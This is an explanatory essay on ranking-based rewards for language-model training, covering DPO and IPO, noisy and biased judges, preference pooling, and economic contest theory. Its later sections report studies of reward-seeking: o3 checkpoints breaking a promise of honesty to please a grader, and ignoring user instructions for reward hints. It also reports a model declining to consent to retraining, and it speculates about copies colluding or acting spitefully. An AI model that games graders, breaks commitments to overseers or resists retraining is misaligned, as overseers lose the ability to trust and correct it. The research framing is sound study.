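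Ranking doesn't remove a judge's errors, and the final advantages don't reveal them. Ranking the same group again would reveal them, because a judge that is guessing produces unrelated rankings each time.

### What happens without any noise

The Bradley-Terry model also has trouble when A wins every recorded comparison with B. A larger difference in strength always fits those results better, so training keeps pushing their estimated strengths apart.

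*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer wins every recorded comparison with another, DPO's optimal policy never writes the losing answer, no matter how strong the KL penalty is. Such one-sided records are likely because most pairs are compared only once. If 80% of readers prefer answer A, a single comparison records a preference of either 100% or 0%, and three comparisons all go to A about half the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training should multiply the odds of writing A by 4, but DPO's optimum multiplies them without limit when A wins every comparison. InstructGPT's method may be more robust in practice because its separate reward model usually stops short of such extreme scores.

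Their alternative, IPO, works with the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1, instead of its log-odds. For each pair,

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)) − log(π₀(y_w | x)/π₀(y_l | x))

Here τ is the penalty strength, and h measures how far training has shifted the policy's odds in favour of the winner. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but IPO's starts to rise once h passes the target. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write two answers, and the first wins every comparison. IPO settles at a probability of 62% for that answer when τ is 1 and 99% when τ is 0.1. DPO goes to 100% in both cases.

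IPO also makes random flips easier to correct. If A wins a share p of many comparisons with B, the best value of h is (p − ½)/τ. A constant flip rate e then multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e, which the developer can undo by lowering τ. A weaker penalty can't fully repair Bradley-Terry strengths, because flips shrink their large gaps more than their small ones.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In Tiapkin and colleagues' language-model test, self-play DPO narrowly beat self-play IPO. Overfitting to single verdicts may matter less when the policy keeps generating new pairs.

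### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Several experiments from 2026 deliberately added errors to training data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test from 0.843 to 0.757. With plain two-way choices, the same replacement would flip 25% of verdicts and halve the signal. The theory predicts a moderate loss like this one, since accuracy on the test depends only on which answer scores higher. Accuracy on safety questions held up particularly well, probably because the differences between those answers were clearer.

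Some methods try to find the bad labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is right, reversed or really a tie. The researchers flipped 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their method beat competing methods at every rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose order would change easily. It beat methods designed for noisy labels, whether the flips were random or systematically favoured shorter answers.

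Artificial label flips may be easier to spot than judges' real mistakes, because a random flip can hit a pair in which one answer is plainly better. Judges make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where either label looks plausible.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied non-random errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and replaced correct answers in the verifier's answer key with wrong answers that the same model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8% when all of it was. Earlier work had found smaller losses, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in its data were right. Dr. GRPO and DAPO's dynamic sampling did not help. With half the key wrong, accuracy with either method stayed more than 3% below that from training on clean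 data.

A wrong entry in the answer key is the same for all 16 samples in a group and on every pass through the data, so more sampling can't average it out. If the policy often gives the wrong answer in the key, GRPO rewards that answer each time. Zhu and Kang cite an experiment in which a model improved greatly although 40% of its rewards were flipped at random. That result is compatible with the harm from wrong key entries, because random flips at that rate shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers to a fifth of its size but don't reverse it. Zhu and Kang object that a rule-based verifier doesn't make random errors.

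Human mistakes can be just as persistent. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 sampled training examples that ask a model to turn questions into database queries. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

### Bias in comparisons and in scores

A comparison can be more biased than two separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from the chat benchmark MT-Bench and rewrote the one that a judge model had rejected. They made it sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering but kept the same facts, including any wrong ones. The judge's preference then changed in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers, but in only 9% when it scored each answer alone. The four judges had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones changed their preferences about as often as the smaller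 ones.

These figures measure how easily a verdict changes, not how often it is right. Some readers might prefer the more assertive version, and a judge that gave nearly every answer the same score would also rarely change its verdict.

A further test partly meets these objections by using formatting instructions that a program can check. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, the judges' scores tied in 85–93% of cases, but in direct comparisons the judges declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed it. The researchers then gave a more assertive tone to answers that broke some of the instructions. Comparisons became much less accurate when the answer broke one or two of the three instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. However, checking formatting rules suits scoring, because the judge doesn't need another answer for reference.

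Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured accuracy directly, as agreement with human choices. They used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored | Ordinary pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, scored | Adversarial pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
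| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Four judges did better by comparing answers on ordinary pairs and by scoring them on adversarial pairs. A fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did better by scoring on both. The advantage of comparing on ordinary pairs may be somewhat overstated, because the judges gave whole-number scores there, which can tie even when people prefer one answer. On the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues used fractional scores, which rarely tie.

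The two studies are consistent if comparing answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they matter. That helps when the better answer is only subtly better and hurts when the worse one is more polished. Training can turn the first situation into the second, because early samples differ mostly in ordinary ways, but more of them resemble the adversarial pairs once the policy has learned what the judge rewards. This may be why Kenton and colleagues' policy exploited the judge faster when it compared two solutions than when it read only one.

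Jeong and colleagues also found that in 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judge's explanation correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write a separate assessment of each answer before comparing them. On adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same accuracy as scoring. On ordinary pairs, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, which was still better than scoring. The judge can reuse each assessment, so a group of eight samples needs only eight assessments, however many matches follow.

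### Tests that favour one kind of training

In the experiments described earlier, tournaments usually gave modest gains over pointwise scores, but many of those tests also used a judge to compare two answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that the form of a test can affect which method looks better.

One study collected scores and comparisons for the same answers, then trained one reward model on each kind of data. Each reward model picked the best of several answers from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over plain Alpaca, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people instead scored each answer separately, training on comparisons lost its lead, with a gain of 4 points against 5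 for training on scores.

The reason seems to be that people and models apply different standards in the two formats. The winner implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58% of pairs for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5. Those figures include cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were less common. In one example, annotators gave the more detailed answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw both. Seeing the answers side by side helped those annotators notice what mattered, whereas Tripathi and colleagues were able to mislead judge models with an assertive tone.

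### When readers want different things

Disagreement between judges can have systematic causes, even though it often looks like noise in the data. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that two judge models from the same company preferred different answers on 7 of 29 questions, even after 50 votes each. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements between human annotators to causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style, not to carelessness.

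Studies of consistency can mix errors with honest disagreement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 20 graduate students by showing each pair of answers in both orders, and it found human judgment far from perfect. But different students judged the two orders, so some of the inconsistency may come from students honestly disagreeing with each other.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's pooled choices ranks answers by their average win rate against all the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Minimizing the loss adjusts each answer's strength until its predicted average win rate matches the one in the data. A stronger answer always has a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by strength also ranks them by win rate. The proof assumes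 unlimited comparisons in which every pair is equally common.

Suppose 60% of readers rank three poems A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Poem A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Poem B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model puts B first, although most readers prefer A. Self-play would move towards A, which beats every alternative. If the dataset had not included C, the reward model would have put A first too, so the result depends on which other poems people compared.

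Readers can also exploit this rule. If A's supporters said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

The Borda count ignores how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. In this example, 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 unit. It is worth 50 units to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 units per user on average, but leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

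The recorded choices would look the same if every user preferred to leave the grant out and the judge had flipped 20% of verdicts at random. A developer who corrected for a 20% flip rate would then conclude that the preference was unanimous, even though a minority of users wanted the grant included.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled order matches the order of average value when the variation between readers is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions differ far more about one answer than about the other. No method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, which is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's result.

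Pooling can also mix comparisons made under different instructions. In one public dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on the helpfulness half in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

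Their alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range is a sign that readers disagree. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment tested the reward models' preferences but not policies trained with them. This caution suits safety better than it suits the grant example, where it could make the chatbot avoid the information that the minority needs.

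### Repeating, swapping and allowing ties

Asking the judge about the same pair several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random flips. If the judge flips 20% of verdicts, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, which raises the remaining signal from 60% to 79%. But one verdict on each of three different pairs would usually teach the policy more. For close pairs, each single verdict is worth 0.36 of a perfect one, or 1.08 for all three, while the majority of three on one pair is worth 0.63. Repeats make more sense when generating samples takes a lot of compute, as with long agent attempts, or when one wrong verdict can do a lot of harm, as in a knockout tournament.

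Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict brings diminishing returns. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. On the hard questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The majority can also be wrong, since rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed it in 5 of 20 cases.

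Making the judge always choose its most likely next token is a less compute-intensive way to reduce flips, but it can hide how close a pair was. It cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. However, a judge that used to split 55 to 45 on a pair may now give the same verdict nearly every time, whether or not it is right.

*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) used repeated rankings to decide which data to keep. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, five times. Only 8.4% of top-ranked answers came first all five times, though random rankings would have produced far fewer. Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst answers to each prompt. In five of six languages, training on only the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings gave better results than training on all of them.

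Devine combined the five rankings to choose the best and worst answers for every model, including the one trained on all the prompts. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of dropping inconsistent prompts, not of ranking five times instead of once. The consistent prompts probably also had larger quality differences between their answers, which could explain some of the gain.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders corrects a judge's preference for one position, but it somewhat weakens the signal. Suppose A is stronger than B by 1 unit, and the judge adds 1 unit to whichever answer comes first. A then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%. An unbiased judge would pick A 73% of the time, so A still comes out ahead, but by a slightly smaller margin. Swapping the order doesn't help with other biases. In a study by Tripathi and colleagues,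 judges read every pair in both orders, and an irrelevant change in tone still altered about a third of their choices.

Recording ties keeps nearly arbitrary verdicts out of training, but judges seldom declare them even when told that they may. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the preferred answer changed. A stricter rule could require several verdicts to agree. If a judge guesses between two equally good answers, at least four of five verdicts will still agree 37.5% of the time, and all five will agree 6.25% of the time. When the verdicts come from different people, such a rule also removes many contested questions from training, because answers that divide readers evenly will tie 62.5% of the time if four of five verdicts must agree and about 94% of the time if all five must.

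## How a model trained by gradient descent differs from a contestant who wants the prize

Lazear and Rosen's workers try harder because they expect effort to improve their chance of a prize. The training methods described so far don't require a policy to expect anything. The training program changes the policy's weights after the comparison, and the result usually never appears in the policy's input.

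The difference is clearest when the prize changes. If an employer announces that the gap between the prizes has doubled, workers who believe the announcement try harder immediately. Doubling a model's reward for winning does not affect the policy's next batch, because its weights are still the same. Its behaviour can change only after an update has used the new rewards.

### The economic assumptions, one at a time

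The worker in the economic model wants money, but a policy doesn't need to want the reward for training to work. The gradient update makes the winning text more likely whether or not the policy represented the reward while writing it.

The worker also dislikes effort, and stops working harder when the added burden outweighs the better chance of winning. A policy has no such stopping point unless the developer builds one in, so training keeps favouring whichever kind of answer wins more often. Nvidia's length correction penalises long answers, and a KL penalty discourages movement away from the reference policy. The KL penalty is the closest counterpart to Lazear and Rosen's cost of effort, because it too rises faster the further the policy moves.

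Some models do stop work early, as if to avoid effort. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 describes the model deciding to end a long code-optimization session. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words repeatedly produced descriptions of tiredness, which the model's own text never mentioned. In another case, the model gave up a literature search after one tool call, apparently because it represented its token budget as nearly exhausted when 2.43 million tokens remained. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details. Even if the descriptions are right, the model may have learned these habits from human writing, and neither case shows it weighing effort against a reward.

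A contestant knows the prizes and the rules before choosing how hard to work. A model's prompt normally describes the task but not the scoring. The GRPO update is the same whether or not the model has information that seven other samples exist.

Workers can also stay out of a contest that pays too little. In the economic model, the level of the prizes therefore determines who enters, and the gap between them determines how hard people work. Only the gap has a counterpart in training, because the baseline cancels any amount added to every reward. A policy can't withdraw from training, and if it refuses a request, the refusal is ranked like any other sample. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5 declined to consent to a proposed retraining but said it would not sabotage anything. Unlike a worker who withholds labour by declining a job, the model could not prevent the retraining just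 by declining.

Finally, workers who compete are separate people, and the winner earns more money. When eight samples from one policy compete, they all come from the same weights, and a single update changes those weights, so no sample keeps a prize. Sparta's pool of ten models is closer to an economic contest because each model has its own weights and reputation, but every model still trains on all the pairs, including those it lost.

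Lazear and Rosen assume in their basic model that contestants are indifferent to risk. This assumption carries over to policy-gradient training because the gradient follows the average reward. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 therefore has the same average effect on a sample's probability as an even chance of 0 or 1.

### Turner's argument about reward

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that researchers often overlook the difference between reinforcing behaviour and creating a desire for reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

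Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never reinforced choices made to get the button pressed, so Turner expects the robot to keep tidying and leave the button alone.

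Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then policies that seek reward, the goal or red objects all earn the same reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't give them this as an aim.

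*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives an example of such a side effect in GRPO. The reward depended only on the final answer, yet training moved the model towards the style of its thinking mode. In a group of five, a correct answer has an advantage of +2 if it is the only correct one and +0.5 if four are correct. Groups with few correct answers tended to come from harder questions, and their correct answers looked more like thinking-mode responses. The largest positive advantages therefore tended to go to responses closer to the thinking style.

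Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Some proofs guarantee that a learner ends up maximizing its reward, but only if it explores every option. For example, a robot that never tries pressing the button can't be reinforced for pressing it.

The essay drew several replies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute is partly about what "target" means. A training algorithm can raise the average reward without producing a policy that thinks about reward. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the process that shapes an agent from the agent's own pursuit of a target when it acts. When a model stops learning at deployment, the shaping process ends but the pursuit continues.

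Language models pose a harder problem for the argument, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward before reinforcement learning begins. Their early samples can therefore include reasoning about reward, and if it helps earn reward, training will reinforce it like any other useful habit. Turner's essay did not analyse the effects of this earlier training. Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doubts that reinforcement learning will spontaneously produce a full reward optimizer.

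Seeking reward is also only one of the motives that training could favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. Another Redwood Research post suggests predicting which motives training favours by asking whether a model with a given motive would cause itself to be selected. For example, a model that only wanted to raise the reward number in a log file would not make itself more likely to be selected by editing the file if training used a different copy of the number. Anders (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward within the current task, particularly when several agents train together. That would make competitive training a likely source of reward-seekers, but the conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment.

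### Evidence that models anticipate the grader

A model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards help, so good behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two a model wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither copy received a reward for acting on these beliefs. The more the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is by this measure.

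The team applied the method to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
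| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of coding style. Its choices changed comparatively little during training when the documents instead presented conflicts among users, company leaders and European law. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

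*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a simpler test of the same training run. The model received an instruction to output one kind of number and a hint that a grader would reward the opposite. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so even when the hint was in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, and sometimes even after a warning that a person would review its reasoning. It did not follow the hint when the label "reward" was changed to "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever stood out in the prompt.

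Models also write about grading without any such prompting. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports that o3's reasoning referred to rewards and oversight more often as training progressed, and that longer reasoning did not explain the increase. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks.

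Anthropic looked for awareness of grading that a version of Mythos 5 didn't write down. Signs of it increased during training, mainly in coding tasks graded by another model. Suppressing the internal representation of being graded lowered the model's reward and made it less likely to advertise its own good conduct or flag minor decisions as judgment calls, but hardly changed its solutions. Most of the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that a grader existed, and little of it appeared in records of real use inside the company. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026), pushing a model's internal state away from the idea of automated grading led to better answers that earned lower scores.

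These results make it hard to maintain that trained models never aim at reward, but they don't show that models meet Turner's definition. The checkpoint that broke its promise still finished the task, so it did not choose reward over the task. The number test comes closer to meeting the definition, because the model ignored the user's request. Both results come from one training run before safety training, and the finished o3 followed the hint less often. The tests also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. None of them examined whether a model believes that it is competing with copies of itself.

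To the extent that a model acts on such beliefs, the economic analysis applies again. Beliefs about the grader changed the late checkpoint's behaviour without any reward for the new behaviour, just as announcing a larger prize changes a worker's. A model that expected only the best of eight attempts to earn a reward could decide to take risks for that reason. But its beliefs might be wrong, and it might then work hard at the wrong thing, like a contestant who misunderstands the rules. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns, and the model did not realise in any of those turns that it was in real use.

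### A gamble that pays without any wish to win

Some predictions about contests hold even if the policy knows nothing about the prize. Suppose that a policy writes eight samples. Seven take a safe approach and score 5. One gambles, scoring 10 with a probability of 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average score is only 3. Ties between safe samples break at random. The average rewards depend on how the developer converts scores into rewards:

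| Reward | The gamble | Each safe sample |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 3 | 5 |
| 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Evenly spaced by rank, from 1 to 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| One point per win in a knockout | 0.90 | 0.87 |

If only the best of eight samples earns a reward and one of them gambles, the gamble wins 30% of the time and the seven safe samples win 10% each. Training therefore makes gambling more likely, and continues to do so even when gambling is common. If seven samples gamble, the one safe sample wins only when all seven fail, which happens 8% of the time, less than an equal share of 12.5%. The policy ends up always gambling, and its average score falls from 5 to 3.

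Evenly spaced rewards, which ArenaRL uses, have the opposite effect because a failed gamble comes last and loses as much reward as a successful one gains. A single knockout tournament that gives a point per win, as in the simpler version of Tournament-GRPO, has almost no effect either way in this example.

Rank rewards also don't depend on how much a successful gamble scores. If it scored 100 instead of 10, the gamble would average 30 and be well worth taking, but its rank rewards would stay the same. GRPO's formula has the same problem when one sample differs from seven equal ones. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the gamble's advantage is +2.65 or −2.65 however large the difference is, and the average is −1.06. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so it would favour the larger gamble.

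Human contestants also gamble, but they do it by thinking ahead. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld notes that when only the top few entries in a programming tournament earn anything, a 10% chance of first place can be worth more than reliably finishing below tenth. Entrants in forecasting competitions may similarly report more extreme predictions than they believe in order to finish first. A policy trained by gradient descent learns to gamble without planning to, because training reinforces winning gambles more often than safe samples.

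### Training for the best of several attempts

The gamble is a mistake if a user reads only one answer, because it averages 3 instead of 5. But if a program can draw eight answers and pick the best, at least one of the eight gambles succeeds 94% of the time, and the best score averages 9.4 instead of 5.

Coding and mathematics problems often allow this, because a program can check each attempt. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes the usual measure, Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

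1 − (1 − p)^K

and its slope is K(1 − p)^(K−1). With eight attempts, raising p by one percentage point adds about 3.8 points to this chance when p is 10%, but only 0.06 points when p is 50%. Training for Pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems that the policy rarely solves. It also has little use for eight versions of the same attempt. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training for the best reward in a set, instead of the average, keeps the model's outputs varied and leads it to solve more problems.

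The simplest way to do this is to give every sample the best score in its group. If one gamble scores 10, the seven other samples also receive 10, so training can reinforce poor answers just because they appeared beside a good one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this problem hitchhiking. A more precise method rewards each sample by how much it raises the group's best score. In the example, a successful gamble then receives 5 and a failed one 0, for an average of 1.5. The safe samples receive 0 because another sample would have scored 5 without them.

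Training for the best of many attempts can make single attempts worse. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an adjustable setting for how strongly training favours high but uncertain rewards. An intermediate value gave a good balance between single-attempt and many-attempt performance. Some competing methods did about as well with 32 attempts but substantially worse with one. Starting with a high value and lowering it later did not improve single-attempt accuracy over a well-chosen fixed value.

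### Prize gaps, step sizes and common shocks

In Lazear and Rosen's example, doubling the prize gap doubles effort. In plain policy-gradient training, doubling the gap between the winner's and the loser's rewards doubles the size of the step without changing its direction, just as doubling the learning rate would. GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. GOPO's larger advantages also acted like a larger step, so its faster learning is hard to interpret.

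The prize gap matters more when the reward includes a KL penalty of fixed strength, because training then balances the gap against that penalty. Doubling the rewards changes the optimal policy exactly as halving the penalty would. The ratio of reward to penalty is therefore analogous to the ratio of the prize to the burden of effort for a worker.

A hard prompt lowers the reward of every sample in a group, much as a common shock such as a recession lowers the sales of everyone in a region. Ranking removes both effects. Employers benefit because workers bear less risk and will accept lower pay. A policy doesn't need compensation for risk, so the developer benefits from a less noisy gradient.

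A developer can get that benefit without ranks by subtracting the average reward of the other samples. This also adds less noise than a contest between two workers. If the luck specific to each sample has a variance of σ², comparing a sample with the average of 15 others gives a variance of about 1.07σ², instead of 2σ² when comparing it with one other. As with workers, ranks are therefore worth using mainly when a judge can order the samples but can't score them reliably.

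### Spite between copies

A worker can improve their chance of winning by sabotaging a rival. In most of the methods described earlier, one sample can't damage another because the policy writes each separately. Debate is an exception by design, since Bob earns more when Alice loses votes. Copies that play a game against each other, or work in the same files, could also sabotage each other.

Oesterheld describes how ranking creates spite in such settings. Suppose players in a tournament occasionally get a chance to secretly make their opponent lose 100 points without losing anything themselves. A player rewarded by rank always has a reason to do this, unlike one rewarded by points, and would even give up a few points for the chance, because the opponent may drop below them in the final table. The incentive is strongest with two players and weaker in a large field, where a random opponent is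 less likely to be a close rival.

Copies that share weights can still learn to harm each other when they are rewarded for finishing ahead. Take a game for two copies in which one move lowers the player's score by 1 point and the opponent's by 5. Training discourages the move if the reward is the player's own score, but encourages it if the reward is for finishing ahead, because the move improves the player's lead by 4 points. The update treats the opponent as fixed, so it doesn't account for the opponent learning the same move. Eventually both copies use it, and each scores 6 points lower while still winning half the time.

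Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the players into two groups. Players in one group meet only players from the other, and the organiser ranks them only within their own group. Players then can't improve their position by hurting an opponent. But each player meets about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less accurate. A developer could do much the same by running several attempts against one opponent and ranking the attempts by their own scores. In the example, a player who made the harmful move would lose a point and gain nothing.

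### Collusion between copies

Workers who collude in a contest gain by saving effort. Rank rewards always add up to the same total, so a group of samples can't earn more by cooperating, and the policy gains nothing from doing less work unless effort is penalized. If the developer penalizes every token, a group of eight short, careless answers would reduce the penalty. But the samples vary at random, and if one happens to be better and the judge notices, it wins and training makes it more likely. A low standard can last only if better samples almost never appear.

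Shared weights would matter more in a model that anticipated training. Two copies with the same prompt run the same computation, so each could expect the other to reach the same decision without communicating, whereas two workers would have to trust each other's promises. A model that wanted to keep its current behaviour could try to make all eight samples equally good, since a tied group has no effect on the weights apart from any KL penalty. A method that forces a ranking would still give unequal rewards, but they would not push the weights in a consistent direction. None of the experiments described here found models doing this.

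### Simulated contestants that reach the predicted equilibrium

Policy-gradient learners can behave like economic contestants if the developer gives them the same payoffs. A simple case is a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 1 and the two efforts are a and b, the first contestant's average payoff is

a/(a + b) − a

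and its slope in a is b/(a + b)² − 1. Suppose that two learners start with the same effort and raise or lower it according to this slope. At an effort of 0.10 the slope is +1.5, so both increase their effort. At 0.40 it is −0.375, so both reduce it. They stop at 0.25, which is the Nash equilibrium. Neither learner has to predict what the other will do or understand what a prize is.

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, tested a harder version with neural networks. Four contestants each valued the prize at between 1 and 1.5, and at first knew only their own value. They bid against each other in pairs, and the higher bidder in each pair advanced, but everyone paid their bid. The two winners then learned something about each other and competed in a Tullock contest. All four contestants shared one network, trained by self-play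 with either PPO or REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method.

The learned bids were very close to the equilibrium economists had worked out by hand. In the version where finalists learned each other's values, a contestant who used the learned strategy against equilibrium opponents lost an average of 0.0001 or less compared with playing the equilibrium. The team also found approximate equilibria for contests with unequal or risk-averse contestants, for which no formula was known.

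Other work partly explains this success. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves that contestants who continuously adjust towards their best response reach the unique equilibrium, even if their costs differ. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that a gradient-type method finds approximate equilibria when extra effort brings constant or diminishing returns. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) uses another gradient-type method to compute strategies for contests with private information.

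Convergence isn't guaranteed, as the circling policies in self-play showed, and learners may not reach the equilibrium theorists expect. In one of Pieroth and colleagues' auctions, three bidders with identical prospects each had their own network. They consistently settled into two bidding high and one bidding low. The low bidder won less often but paid less when it won. A single shared network would have given all three the same strategy.

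These learners match the theory more closely than language models do, for several reasons. Their payoff subtracts the cost of every bid, so training has a stopping point. An action is a single number, so trying random nearby bids quickly shows whether a slightly higher or lower one would earn more. An exact formula replaces the judge, and in the final round it uses each contestant's probability of winning instead of a random result, which removes much of the noise. The game stays the same for thousands of updates. A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, learns from an imperfect judge, and often stops training after a few hundred steps. It also starts with habits from earlier training that may have nothing to do with the contest.

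The networks in the elimination contest also receive the value of the prize as an input. Once trained, they adjust their bids to a new prize value without another update, as a worker would. A language model can respond this way only if its prompt or earlier training has given it some information about what the judge rewards.
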